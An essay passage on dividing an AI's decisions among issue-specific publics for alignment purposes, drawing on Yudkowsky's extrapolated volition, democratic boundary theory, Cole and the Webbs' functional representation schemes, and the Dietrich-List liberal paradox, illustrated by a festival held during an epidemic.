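# Dividing an AI's decisions into issues when they affect several domains at once

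## Why giving each issue its own public requires telling issues apart

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides this work into a technical problem and a normative one. The normative problem is deciding which constraints an AI should follow, which includes deciding whose values should count.

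People are often misinformed or have not thought a matter through, so their present wishes are an unreliable guide for an AI. One long-standing suggestion is that an AI should instead serve a person's extrapolated volition, which is what the person would want if they were better informed and had reflected more. The extrapolation base is the set of people whose extrapolated volitions the AI should serve. It might contain everyone alive, the citizens of one country, or only the engineers who built the system.

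The base might also change with the question. Under an issue-specific base, each issue has its own public, the group whose values count on that issue. One group's considered values settle questions of health, for example, and another's settle questions of culture. This is attractive because people get their way on what concerns them and cannot impose their views on other matters. But it requires a partition, a division of all the AI's decisions into issues or into domains (functional fields such as health, the economy or culture), and many decisions do not fit into just one. Closing a port affects jobs, the spread of disease and the habits of a town. Several publics have a claim to a cross-cutting decision like this, which has substantial effects in more than one domain.

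### One base for every question

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained volition through a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. He decides to take A, but in an ordinary sense he wants B, so handing him A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky extended the idea from missing facts to missing thought and self-knowledge, and from one man to humanity. A very powerful AI would aim for what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these volitions cohere. As Yudkowsky first described coherence, a strong and clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60 percent, so it differs from a majority vote.

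Yudkowsky's proposal uses all of humankind as the base for every decision. He chose this partly because he thought programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and partly to give nobody a motive to fight over the machine's starting design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends this base against wider ones that would include other mammals or the dead, and against a narrower one limited to contributors to the project. It argues that "everyone now living" is a simple line on which rival parties could converge. A commenter on the page disagreed, listing other candidates, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations, and doubting that any of them stood out.

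A single base doesn't require dividing decisions into issues. The same people answer every question, so it doesn't matter whether a question is about health or culture. Arbital does separate some questions from others. After extrapolation, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine, while people would still differ over pizza toppings, so the AI should act on the agreement and leave the toppings alone. But the AI draws that line after consulting everyone, based on where they agreed. With an issue-specific base, the lines must be drawn before anyone is consulted, because they determine whom to consult.

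A single base can even reflect that some people care more than others. Arbital points to a parliamentary model, devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a different purpose, in which participants can use much of their limited influence on one matter. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevail over a majority that hardly minded either way. But the model doesn't distinguish between caring about a decision and having a right to a say in it. Arrhenius (2018), in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, imagines someone so disgusted by another person's choice of reading that his well-being suffers. He should still have no power over it. If only strength of preference counts, outsiders who detest a minority's ritual have a say in it unless they stop detesting it on reflection. An issue-specific base could exclude them from the start.

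Yudkowsky considered splitting up the base by giving each individual his or her own volition, but rejected this as a starting point. The programmers would have to set the rules for how the separate volitions interact, and nobody would have the standing to revise those rules afterwards. If humankind decided together, it could always move to individual rule later. The same objection applies to giving each issue its own public. If a health public has authority over health and a culture public has authority over culture, even together they have no authority over the boundary between the two. Either someone must fix that boundary permanently at the outset, or a general public must have the power to redraw it, which would indirectly restore a single base.

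### Why each issue might have its own public

The case for varying the base comes from the all-affected principle in democratic theory. In Arrhenius's version, the people whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have influence over it that depends on how much it affects them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, the Roman law code, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The principle's appeal is clearest when a decision affects people across a border who can't vote on it. Sweden put its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament and the Danes had hardly any say, though Arrhenius notes that the Danes would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident.

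*Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) describes two rivals to the all-affected principle. One gives a say to everyone subject to a decision, and the other to everyone who shares a national, social or cultural affinity. The all-affected principle is the most relevant to issues because different questions affect different people, even within one town under the same laws.

Dahl noticed this in 1970 and found it troubling. In an example that Fung and Gray take from him, three people in one city may have similar stakes in schooling but quite different ones in zoning, which raises the question of whether two of them should have a vote on one issue and not the other. Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering paper on the subject in 1983, objected that the principle would require a different constituency for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that it would, but denies that this is an objection. He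 treats the principle as an ideal for judging institutions, much as a utilitarian may judge laws by their effect on welfare without calculating welfare for every decision. Existing arrangements approximate the ideal by sending different types of issue to different bodies. Arrhenius also allows influence to take forms other than a simple vote, such as vetoes, weighted votes or only a right to join the discussion. An issue-specific public looks crude by comparison, since a person is either in it or out of it.

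Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that constantly changing the electorate is more than an inconvenience. The minority usually loses a single vote, but over a long series of votes on varied matters, each member of a stable body can expect to win some of the time. Miller thinks political equality depends on this. His argument counts against any scheme that splits the series up by subject.

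An AI that could predict people's extrapolated volitions would not have to convene them, so the impracticality that worried Whelan would matter less than it does for a city. The AI would still need a measure of who is affected. For Arrhenius, a decision affects a person when the options differ in value for that person. If one policy leaves a group at minus 10 and the alternative leaves it at 0, the group has ten units at stake whichever policy is chosen. Whether someone is affected therefore depends on the particular options, whereas an issue is a bundle of decisions grouped in advance because they tend to affect the same people. Comparing who has most at stake also requires putting infection, lost earnings and a missed rite on one scale, and Arrhenius leaves the construction of that scale to future work. An AI could avoid dividing decisions into issues by drawing up a new public for each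 decision, but it would then itself have to weigh health against culture, a judgement that the scheme's designers presumably wanted to leave to people.

No published AI proposal appears to use issue-specific extrapolation bases. The idea combines Yudkowsky's extrapolation with the all-affected principle, and most of the argument for it has to come from political theory. Several recent papers come close. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) still describes extrapolated volition as what humanity would want collectively. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* discusses letting everyone affected by an AI's alignment determine its constraints. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a negotiation among several parties, arguing that values common to all humanity would be too abstract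 to guide a system. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes Yudkowsky's framing as unhelpful because it makes moral disagreement look like a product of misunderstanding or too little thought. These papers mostly increase the number of groups whose values count, but none appears to assign different groups to different issues.

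### The neglected question of scope

The question of who belongs in a deciding body is known among theorists as the boundary problem. Miller argues that it has three variables. Constituency is who decides. Territory is where, and to whom, the decision applies (Miller calls this "domain", a word better kept for functional fields such as health). Scope is which issues are on the body's agenda. Ideally the three match, and a group decides issues that are properly its own for an area that it alone inhabits. When they do not match, changing any one of them may fix the mismatch.

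Miller complains that the literature has concentrated on constituency and neglected scope, perhaps because writers have states in mind and assume that a state may decide anything within its borders. That assumption plainly fails for lower levels of government. Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection in the city but has no power over health services, and it is far from obvious that this is undemocratic. Settling who deserves a voice also doesn't settle which body should decide. Miller writes that fishermen should have a say in how fishing quotas are allocated, but that this leaves open whether a local, regional or national body should allocate them.

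When an AI serves one region through several publics, the scope of a question almost entirely determines whose values the AI consults. The territory is fixed, so once the AI classifies a question as a health question, it consults the public for health issues. The difficulty that other theorists find in choosing the people therefore becomes a difficulty in choosing the subject.

Miller also gives a reason for having a separate culture public. He argues that a majority falls short of political equality when it decides every cultural question its own way, with no concession to minorities, and that boundaries that put everyone in one undifferentiated unit also fall short. But one of his remedies is to merge two units when neither can decide anything without significantly affecting the other. Health and culture may work well as separate units for most of the year but meet that condition during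 an epidemic.

### Cutting government into tasks

Governments have long divided their work by subject. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, distinguish two ways of dispersing authority. General-purpose jurisdictions combine many functions, exist at only a few levels and nest inside one another, so that a resident has one city, one province and one country. Task-specific jurisdictions each do one job at whatever scale suits it, and they overlap. A household may be in a water district, a fire district and a hospital district, each with different boundaries. In the San Francisco Bay Area of the late 1970s, public rail and bus service involved seven overlapping bodies. Issue-specific publics would be task-specific jurisdictions in which an AI does the work of government offices.

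The United States has many such bodies, called special districts. Hooghe and Marks report 12,340 in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002, 91 percent of them with a single function. The 2002 figure comes from a preliminary report by the U.S. Census Bureau (2002), whose final count for that year was 35,052. The Bureau's *Governments Organization Summary Report* (2026) puts the number at 40,199 in 2025, up from 39,555 in 2022. This growth is good evidence that people find it useful to give single tasks to separate bodies, but weaker evidence that an AI could divide questions of value in the same way. The districts mostly provide services such as water supply, sewerage, fire protection, cemeteries and libraries, and a single decision seldom involves a conflict between two of these, such as sewerage and libraries.

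Dividing the work among jurisdictions creates a need for coordination. When one jurisdiction's policies affect others, they have to negotiate, and Hooghe and Marks adopt the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's rule that negotiation becomes exponentially harder as the number of parties grows, until it is impractical. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, but in a large group punishment is harder and members can gain by free riding. General-purpose government limits the problem by keeping the number of jurisdictions small. Task-specific government lets the number grow and tries to reduce the need for coordination by dividing the work into tasks that don't affect one another.

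That strategy rests on an assumption that Hooghe and Marks take from the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, who called systems "nearly decomposable" when most interactions take place within the parts and few between them. In the short run the parts behave more or less independently, and over the long run they are connected only in the aggregate. Hooghe and Marks concede in a footnote that scholars dispute whether public policy fits this description. Donald Chisholm, who studied the Bay Area's transit bodies, thought that most systems are nearly decomposable. Other scholars find that coordination remains a problem, and Hooghe and Marks themselves note that the international convention on biodiversity overlaps with the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property.

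The assumption matters more for an AI than for a water district for two further reasons. In a general-purpose body, a group that gives way on one subject can get something on another, but single-issue publics have nothing to trade. Many task-specific jurisdictions also handle deep disagreement by letting people leave for a competitor, whereas people in a region whose services are run by one AI would have to move away.

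### A festival during an outbreak

Suppose an AI runs a region's public services, including clinics, transport and licences for public events. An infectious disease is spreading, and a ten-day religious festival is about to begin. The AI must decide whether the festival goes ahead. The health public, on reflection, would call it off, because crowds and shared meals spread the disease. The culture public would hold it, because the date is part of its meaning and a year without it is a grave loss for many of the faithful. The economy public might favour either choice. Traders earn a large part of their year's income in those ten days, but a worse outbreak afterwards might shut their shops for longer.

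All three publics have a claim under the all-affected principle, but under an issue-specific base the AI needs to know which of them to consult. The festival is both a health issue and a cultural issue, so whoever chooses which to ask about first largely decides the result. The festival will probably take place if it is treated as a cultural issue, but probably not if it is treated as a health issue.

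The label influences the outcome without fully determining it. A public is a group of people who can weigh several considerations, so members of the health public may love the festival and let it go ahead if the danger is slight. The label matters more when the publics differ more. If the same people made up all three, the label would make no difference, and the region would again have a single base.

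Whether the festival counts as a health issue depends partly on facts, since hardly anyone would think of it as one in a year without an outbreak. But a test based on whether expected infections pass some threshold also requires a value judgment. Choosing a threshold of 50 infections rather than 5,000 means taking a different view of how much illness a festival is worth, which is what the health and culture publics disagree about. The classifier, meaning the person, body, rule or model that assigns a decision to a domain, therefore can't determine who gets to resolve the disagreement without favoring one side.

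Cutting the decision into smaller pieces helps only with the parts of the festival that nobody was disputing, where Simon's near-independence holds. The AI could leave the order of prayers to the culture public, the fees for market stalls to the economy public and the ventilation of the halls to the health public. The shared meal is hard to assign to one public because it is both a rite and a route of infection. So is the number of pilgrims who may come, which matters to all three.

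People have tried three main ways of handling decisions that affect several domains. A priority rule gives the decision to one domain or fixes the order in which the domains decide. A joint body decides on behalf of several domains. Under a system of weights, each domain scores every option, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. All three require somebody to draw up a list of domains first.

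## Cole's joint council for questions that touch several functions

A century ago British socialists argued about whether a society should have several legislatures, each for a different subject. Cole (1922), in *Guild Socialism*, describes guild socialism as a school of socialist thought that began in England early in the twentieth century and applied some principles of medieval industrial organisation to modern industry. Its supporters wanted the people who worked in an industry to govern it. They were rebelling against the Fabians, the established socialists of the day, who trusted the state to govern industry. *Fabianism and Guild Socialism* singles out G. D. H. Cole, then a young Oxford academic, among the theorists of the revolt.

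In *Social Theory*, Cole (1920) extended the scheme from industry to organised social life in general. He also proposed a joint council to settle questions that concerned several bodies at once.

### As many votes as interests

Cole argues that a person can represent a definite purpose that a number of people share, such as running a railway or buying food at a fair price, but cannot represent another person's whole will. Members of Parliament fail, in his view, because voters choose them for no particular purpose and then expect them to deal with whatever comes up. He would replace "one man, one vote" with "as many votes as interests", allowing each person only one vote on each interest. A miner who also belongs to a consumers' society and takes part in politics would vote in three associations and count equally with the other members in each.

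People choose which of these publics to join. Someone who doesn't care about a subject waives the vote on it. Cole doesn't mind this, because he thinks many keen voters are best, a few keen voters next best, and a vast uninformed electorate worst. Under the all-affected principle, by contrast, a patient who has never thought about health policy still has a claim to influence it. An AI that worked from extrapolated volitions could count that patient, because it would work out what the patient would want after learning more. Cole's worry about ignorant voters would then be a much weaker reason for keeping a public small.

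Each functional association also makes law, with its own legislature and executive, and its laws have a standing comparable to the state's. Cole admits that this proposal is startling. Older theorists guarded against tyranny by separating those who make laws from those who carry them out, but Cole thinks this separation has broken down. In his view, modern business is so complicated that Parliament passes vague statutes and lets ministers fill in the rest by order, while legislators meddle in administration through questions and committees. He therefore divides power by the content of a decision instead of the stage it has reached.

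Cole's argument can also be used against him, because if complicated business blurred the line between making law and applying it, it may also blur the lines between functions. A measure with many technical parts is likely to affect people in several ways. Two associations with equal authority to legislate can also give the same person opposite orders. For example, a health association might forbid large gatherings in the same week that a cultural association requires its members to attend one.

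### Why no single body may settle shared questions

Cole argues that the state should not resolve such a clash, though most people would expect it to because it includes everyone in its area and a trade union includes only some. In his view, people belong to the state only for certain purposes and pursue others elsewhere. If the state judged between producers and consumers, it would be one association ruling on the affairs of others. No other association could do better, since each is separate from the rest.

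Cole also does not think the people can do the job directly. A referendum lets them vote only yes or no, without discussing or amending the proposal, and on all but the broadest issues the real power passes to whoever drafts the question. An AI that estimated what a public would want on reflection would face a similar problem, because someone must still describe the options.

Cole also argues for a joint council because he thinks the power to imprison people must be shared by all the essential associations. Every association has some power to coerce. It can fine or expel its members, and a union can keep a man out of a job by refusing to work beside him. But if one association alone could imprison people, it would be master of the others, and if each of them could, they would repeat what he calls the "cat-and-dog fight" between Church and State in the Middle Ages. The council, on which all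 the essential associations would sit, would also control the courts, the police and the armed forces, and would decide on war and peace. It could not put anyone to death, because people hand over only part of themselves to social organisation, and execution would take the whole person.

Cole's council would be closer to a court of appeal than to a legislature: "It does not in the normal case initiate; it decides." Each association would do its own work, and a question would go to the council only if it affected people in more than one capacity. Cole expected readers to say that this sounds like a parliament with an odd electoral system, so he contrasts it with a popular proposal to replace the House of Lords with a chamber of occupations, under which both chambers would still deal with every kind of law.

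The design has an advantage in the case of the festival during an outbreak. The culture association would license the festival, the health association would appeal, and the council would hear both. Somebody would only have to agree that the festival was both a health question and a cultural one, which would leave the outcome open, whereas having to choose one label would nearly settle it. But Cole's answer to his critics addresses only how often the council acts. The council would still be very powerful when it did act, because it has the last word and the army behind it.

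Cole revised the scheme almost at once. In an October 1920 preface to the second edition, he explained that nearly all his changes concerned the state. He now thought his earlier arguments for giving the state certain functions justified giving them only to some body that everyone belongs to. Several such bodies might share the work, each dealing with a different group of questions that called for a different kind of ability. He renamed his fifth chapter from "The State" to "The State and Inclusive Association".

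Under Cole's revision, the bodies that handle the functions he had once given to the state would all have the same members, because everyone would belong to each of them. An AI that consulted the members' extrapolated volitions would therefore get the same answer whichever of these bodies it chose. In Cole's society the choice would still matter, because people would elect different representatives to each body. Occupational associations, such as one for miners, would still have different members.

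The preface refers readers to another book, *Guild Socialism Re-stated*, for the practical details. There Cole calls the joint body the Commune and gives it more to do. It settles differences between the functional bodies and rules on the boundaries between them, but it also allocates resources among them. Allocating resources changes the council's character, because it has to compare the claims of every function whenever it draws up a budget, rather than wait for complaints as a court can.

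### Who decides that a question is shared

Someone has to judge whether a question affects more than one function. The comparison with a court of appeal and the Commune's authority over boundaries both suggest that an association would bring a complaint and the council would decide whether to hear it. The council would then be ruling on the extent of its own power. Ordinary courts do this constantly without taking over the rest of government. The council also normally can't take up a question unless someone brings it, which helps limit its power.

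But people with no association on the council may have nobody to appeal for them. Street traders who lose a year's earnings when the festival closes could be in this position if the economic associations mainly represent large employers and organised workers.

Timing is a further problem. If the culture association's licence stays in force during the appeal, the festival may be over before the council rules. If an appeal suspends the licence, the health association can stop the festival by appealing at the last moment. In an emergency, the rule on whether the licence stays in force therefore decides the case, and it favours one domain before the council has considered the arguments.

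The council's membership is harder still to settle. Cole calls an association essential when it performs a function "vital to the coherent working of Society", without which society would be lopsided or incomplete. Three kinds generally qualify: political associations, vocational associations, which people join as producers, and what he calls appetitive associations, which they join as consumers. He treats religion separately. Cole leaves open which actual associations are essential at a given time, calling this "a practical question" outside the scope of a work of theory.

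That is a reasonable division of labour for an author, but whoever answers the practical question decides who gets a seat. Someone who would find life without festivals incomplete will want culture represented, while someone who regards festivals as a pleasant extra will not, and the criterion can't settle their disagreement. Cole also says new functions become necessary as society's work grows, so the question will recur. If the sitting members decide whom to admit, they have a motive to exclude a newcomer who would vote against them. If an outside body decides, it has authority over the council. Yudkowsky complains that someone must set the rules between separate volitions and that nobody then has the standing to revise those rules, and nearly the same complaint applies here.

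The more finely a society divides its functions, the fewer decisions fall wholly within one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every decision belongs mainly to one function and has a one-in-five chance of substantially affecting each of the others, independently of the rest. With three functions, 64 percent of decisions would concern a single association. With six, the share would fall to about 33 percent, and with eleven, to about 11 percent. Real effects are not independent in this way, and the chance would be much lower than one in five where tasks barely affect one another, but the downward trend is still clear enough.

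Cole has a good defence, because associations can share a question without disagreeing about it. His council hears appeals, so it has nothing to do when they agree. With six functions, if the associations settled nine in ten of their shared questions themselves, the council would hear only about 7 percent of all decisions. The prospect of an appeal might also make the associations more willing to bargain.

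Whether the council works then depends on how much the associations disagree. Cole concedes, when he turns to economics, that a deep division over any essential function can prevent every association from doing its proper work. He mainly has class conflict in mind but says that religious differences have had the same effect. His council is therefore better suited to a society whose functions conflict occasionally than to a region split between people who would die for the festival and people who are afraid of dying from it.

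The council's composition makes this worse. When two associations disagree, the others can judge between them with some detachment. But the festival affects health, culture and the economy, and if those are the main functions represented, every judge is also a party to the dispute. A joint council is therefore least like a court in cases that affect the most functions, which are the cases it exists to handle.

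Cole also warns that committee members grow loyal to one another and start to protect colleagues they know to be second-rate. His remedy is a permanent association behind each representative, ready to criticise and if necessary recall him. This remedy is weaker for the joint council, which has the most power, because the council is a congress of the supreme bodies of each function and its members are a step further from ordinary voters.

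### The Webbs' two parliaments

Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the best-known Fabians, published their own scheme in 1920 as *A Constitution for the Socialist Commonwealth of Great Britain*. The political scientist Harold Laski (1925) summarised it carefully in *A Grammar of Politics* before attacking it. According to Laski, the Webbs thought one legislature could no longer cope with the volume of modern business, so they proposed two equal and independent ones. A Political Parliament would handle defence, foreign relations and justice, while a Social Parliament would oversee the industries and services the community depends on.

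The Webbs divided subjects between two parliaments, but the same voters would elect both. They would choose the Political Parliament as they already chose the House of Commons, and the Social Parliament in a similar way. The Political Parliament would have a cabinet. The Social Parliament would sit for a fixed term, except in special circumstances, and work through committees, on the model of the London County Council, with each chairman responsible only for his own committee. *Representation without Democracy*, a study of the plan published in 1954, quotes the Webbs' view that the Social Parliament must "control but not administer". National boards would manage the industries, and a standing committee could confer with a board about its results but could not interfere with its discretion. Cole thought that the line between making policy and carrying it out had already broken down, so he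 had reason to doubt that this arrangement would last.

Unlike Cole in *Social Theory*, the Webbs described in some detail what would happen when the bodies disagreed. By Laski's account, the two parliaments would first hold a conference. If that failed, they would sit together and the total vote would decide. If that did not break the deadlock, the Webbs suggested a referendum or fresh elections to both parliaments. Changes to the constitution would also go to a joint session.

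Finance was the most delicate part of the Webbs' plan. The Social Parliament would take over all the financial powers of the House of Commons. The Political Parliament would work out how much it needed for the army or the courts and submit a request, which the Social Parliament could apparently accept or reject but not alter item by item. The Webbs also allowed for an annual joint session on finance and a standing joint committee to prepare the estimates. They thought the arrangement protected liberty, because the Political Parliament would need money from the Social Parliament to rearm, and the Social Parliament would need the Political Parliament's agreement to make people use a public service on pain of punishment.

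Laski criticised the joint session because it could overrule the parliament responsible for the matter. If each parliament has 300 members, the Social Parliament might reject the army's budget by 200 votes to 100 while the Political Parliament, which is responsible for defence, supports it by 160 to 140. The budget would then fail in the joint session by 340 to 260. Laski thought that the Political Parliament would have to resign because of people who could not criticise the details of its policy and would not have to carry it out. A larger Political Parliament would carry more weight in the joint session, but with 600 members divided in the same proportion, the budget would still fail by 480 to 420.

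Cole expected the parliament that controlled taxation to take the real power sooner or later and leave the other in charge of a narrow field. He didn't think joint committees would solve this problem. The two parliaments would need one for every important subject. If they usually accepted a committee's proposals, the committee would be the real government, and if they usually refused, they would have to sit together almost continuously.

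### Laski's objection and the best reply to it

These complaints about machinery rest on Laski's argument that foreign policy and economic policy can't be separated. He gives tariffs, state purchases of raw materials and guarantees for international loans as examples of business that would belong to both parliaments. From 1918 the Labour Party had argued that an agreement with Russia would help to relieve unemployment, but the Webbs' plan would give relations with Russia to one parliament and unemployment to the other. If the state owned the mines and railways and the workers went on strike, the Political Parliament would have to keep order but could not settle the strike. If keeping order required the trains to run, it would also have to start managing railways. Laski concludes that once a legislature gets down to making law, "any attempt at compartmentalising it is purely verbal".

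He aimed that argument at the Webbs. His objections to Cole were different, and the most important was about how to divide seats among the associations. A miner's work matters to society in a way that a diamond cutter's does not, so giving their associations equal seats would be absurd, yet Laski thought nobody could work out the right proportions. He pointed to Germany's Economic Council, whose founders had struggled over its composition and reached only a rough compromise. The council gave useful advice on industrial matters but lacked the moral authority to decide anything. A medical guild would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since general practitioners would dominate it and speak for nurses and dentists as well.

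Laski adds that functional representatives have no special claim to decide general questions. If they answer as doctors or miners, their opinion has no special value outside medicine or mining. If they take a broader view, they are speaking as citizens, and their guild has no particular reason to have sent them. He also asks how large Cole's council would be, how it would choose judges and who would nominate them. He thought ordinary voters had to be able to understand a system of government, or the people who did understand it would manipulate it.

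The dilemma seems less damaging than the problem of weight. A doctor on a joint council can tell the others how fast a disease spreads in a crowded hall, and then take part as a citizen in deciding what to do. Judges and jurors hear expert evidence without thinking that it settles the case. Laski is right, though, that the doctor has no professional answer to how many infections a festival is worth.

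Cole's strongest reply to the claim about subjects is that his associations can overlap freely as long as someone hears their disputes. The Webbs needed separable subjects because each of their parliaments had to legislate on its own subjects. Laski's own constitution also has divisions. He wanted one powerful assembly and a cabinet of ten or twelve ministers, each in charge of a large category of policy, and he accepted that the minister for health could not also run defence. The cabinet would have to mark out the departments and then co-ordinate them. A trade agreement that affects unemployment would cross a departmental boundary just as it crosses the boundary between two parliaments.

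Laski could answer that his ministers share responsibility for the whole of policy. They belong to one party, and the same voters can remove them all. When health and trade policy conflict, the prime minister and cabinet must choose, and everyone knows whom to blame. In Cole's system, the culture association could blame the council for cancelling the festival, and the council's members could blame one another. This clearer accountability is a serious advantage for the single assembly, but it doesn't show that subjects are impossible to divide.

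Laski's demand for consistency is easier to resist. He thought it absurd to have a liberal policy in health and a reactionary one in education. But people who favour separate publics may want exactly that. If the public for education is more conservative than the public for health, a uniform programme has to override one of them. Consistency across subjects matters when one policy undermines another, as when a school timetable defeats a vaccination campaign, but much less when the policies only express different outlooks.

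### A joint body that only advises

Britain has since set up a joint body with much less power than Cole had in mind. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in July 2020 with three members: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law) and Ofcom (the communications regulator). The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. The forum has no legal powers of its own. The four regulators meet and plan joint work, but each still answers for its own duties and makes its own decisions.

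Such a forum is well suited to AI systems because one product can fall under several sets of rules. In April 2022 the forum published two discussion papers about algorithms, one of them on auditing. From April 2024 it ran a year-long pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A firm with a new product could ask a question that fell within the remit of at least two of the regulators and receive informal advice in one joint reply. For example, a company building an AI assistant for bank customers could ask what it had to do under both data protection law and financial regulation.

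This works well when a firm can satisfy all the rules at once. The assistant can protect personal data and also give fair financial information, so the regulators can combine their requirements without deciding which matters more. The allocation of seats is also less urgent when a council only advises. The German council that Laski described could be useful despite its rough composition because its votes bound no one. Similarly, four regulators can meet without first agreeing how to weigh competition against privacy.

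The festival case is different. When the risk is modest, better ventilation and smaller crowds might satisfy everyone, and a forum of health, culture and economic representatives would be a good place to find that out. If the health public still wanted to cancel the festival and the culture public still wanted to hold it, a joint report could only record the disagreement. When British regulators reach this point, Parliament can change their duties and courts can interpret them. An AI with only issue-specific publics would have no general authority to turn to, so its designers would have to give some joint body the power to decide. They would then face the problems of seats and jurisdiction that Cole left for later.

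## What happens when separate groups decide linked questions

Cole expected his associations to clash, so he designed a joint council to settle their disputes. If a designer instead gives each public a few questions of its own and no say on the rest, the combined decisions can contradict each other even when every individual's views are consistent. Dietrich and List (2008) proved this in *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation*. Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no views on connected propositions into one set of group views.

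They begin with an expert committee that has to judge three propositions:

- a: carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold.
- b: there will be global warming.
- a → b: if emissions are above the threshold, there will be global warming.

Half of a committee's members are experts on a, and the other half on a → b. The committee lets each half settle the proposition it knows about. Its constitution also requires it to respect any judgment all its members share.

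| Proposition | Half that knows about a | Half that knows about a → b | Committee, following its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| a → b | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| b | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

A committee might defer to half its members on whether emissions are high, to the other half on whether high emissions would cause warming, and to any unanimous judgment. The first half thinks emissions are high but doesn't believe that high emissions would cause warming. The second half believes they would, but thinks emissions are low. Each half is consistent and nobody expects warming, yet the committee must hold that emissions are high, that high emissions cause warming and that there will be no warming. To avoid this contradiction, it must overrule one half on its speciality or reject a judgment that every member shares.

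### The theorem and its proof

The agenda, X, consists of every proposition p that the group must judge and its negation, ¬p ("not p"). Each person i has a judgment set Aᵢ, the propositions in X that i accepts. A judgment set is complete if it contains one member of every pair p and ¬p, and consistent if everything in it could be true together. A rule G turns the judgment sets of all n people into one collective set, G(A₁, …, Aₙ).

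A group M has a decision right on p if its members can settle the question by agreeing. If they all accept p, it is in the collective set, and if they all reject p, it is not. The same holds for ¬p. Dietrich and List deliberately keep this definition weak, so it requires nothing when the members of M disagree. Unanimity requires that if every person i accepts p, meaning p is in Aᵢ, then p is in the collective set G(A₁, …, Aₙ).

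The last definition concerns links between questions. Two propositions p and q are conditionally dependent if there is an answer to each, p* (either p or ¬p) and q* (either q or ¬q), and a set Y of propositions in X, such that:

- {p*} ∪ Y is consistent,
- {q*} ∪ Y is consistent, but
- {p*, q*} ∪ Y is inconsistent.

Two propositions are conditionally dependent if, for some set of propositions Y, an answer to each is compatible with Y but the two answers together are not. On the committee, a and a → b are conditionally dependent when Y contains only ¬b, because each is compatible with ¬b but together they imply b. An agenda is connected if every two propositions in it are conditionally dependent.

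No rule on a connected agenda can meet four conditions at once (Theorem 2). The rule must give a result for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgment sets, give each of two groups with no shared members a decision right on at least one question, respect unanimity, and always produce consistent results. If the agenda is not connected, some rule can meet all four.

The proof constructs a case in which the rule gives inconsistent answers. Suppose one group has a decision right on p and another has one on q. Because the agenda is connected, there are answers p* and q* and a set Y as described above. Since {p*} ∪ Y and {q*} ∪ Y are each consistent, a person could accept all of either one and answer the remaining questions without contradiction. Suppose every member of the first group does this with {p*} ∪ Y, every member of the second group does it with {q*} ∪ Y, and everyone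 else does it with either one. The rule must accept p* because the first group agrees on it, q* because the second group does, and everything in Y because everybody does. The collective set then contains {p*, q*} ∪ Y, which is inconsistent.

Replacing decision rights with vetoes doesn't avoid the problem if the rule has to answer every question, because a group that can block ¬p can then force p. This objection applies to Arrhenius's suggestion that influence might take the form of a veto.

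### Sen's liberal paradox

The theorem generalizes a well-known result by the economist Amartya Sen. His result, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), concerns rankings of outcomes. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people once thought obscene, and two possible readers, Lewd and Prude. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd.

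A liberal society lets Lewd and Prude each decide whether to read the book. Lewd chooses to read it, and Prude chooses not to. Society therefore ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. If society also respects that shared preference, its ranking becomes circular.

Dietrich and List derive Sen's paradox from their theorem by treating "x is preferable to y" as a proposition. The theorem applies because the ordinary rules of ranking, such as the rule that if x beats y and y beats z then x beats z, make the agenda connected. The theorem also covers factual judgments and policies, and groups as well as individuals.

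In *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation*, Li proved a similar result for groups that decide which arguments defeat which. The science blog Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung found the conflict even among people who describe the same events in different terms. For example, a doctor might describe a religious rite as a crowd, while a worshipper would describe it as a rite.

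Replacing yes-or-no answers with degrees of confidence doesn't remove the conflict either. *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg 2017, corrigendum 2021) extends the paradox to groups that combine their members' probabilities. Suppose that on the carbon dioxide committee, the experts on a put its probability at 90 percent, the experts on a → b put theirs at 90 percent, and everybody puts b at 10 percent. Each half can hold its view coherently by giving a low probability to the other half's proposition. But if the committee adopts both groups' expert figures, it must give b a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 80 percent, even though every member puts it at 10 percent.

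### The festival as two questions

An AI deciding about a festival during an outbreak might face two propositions, "the festival takes place" (F) and "the limit on gatherings is lifted" (C). The culture public has the right to decide F, and the health public has the right to decide C. Accepting a proposition here means wanting it to be true, though Dietrich and List also allow it to mean believing it.

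| | F | C | F → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture public | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Health public | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
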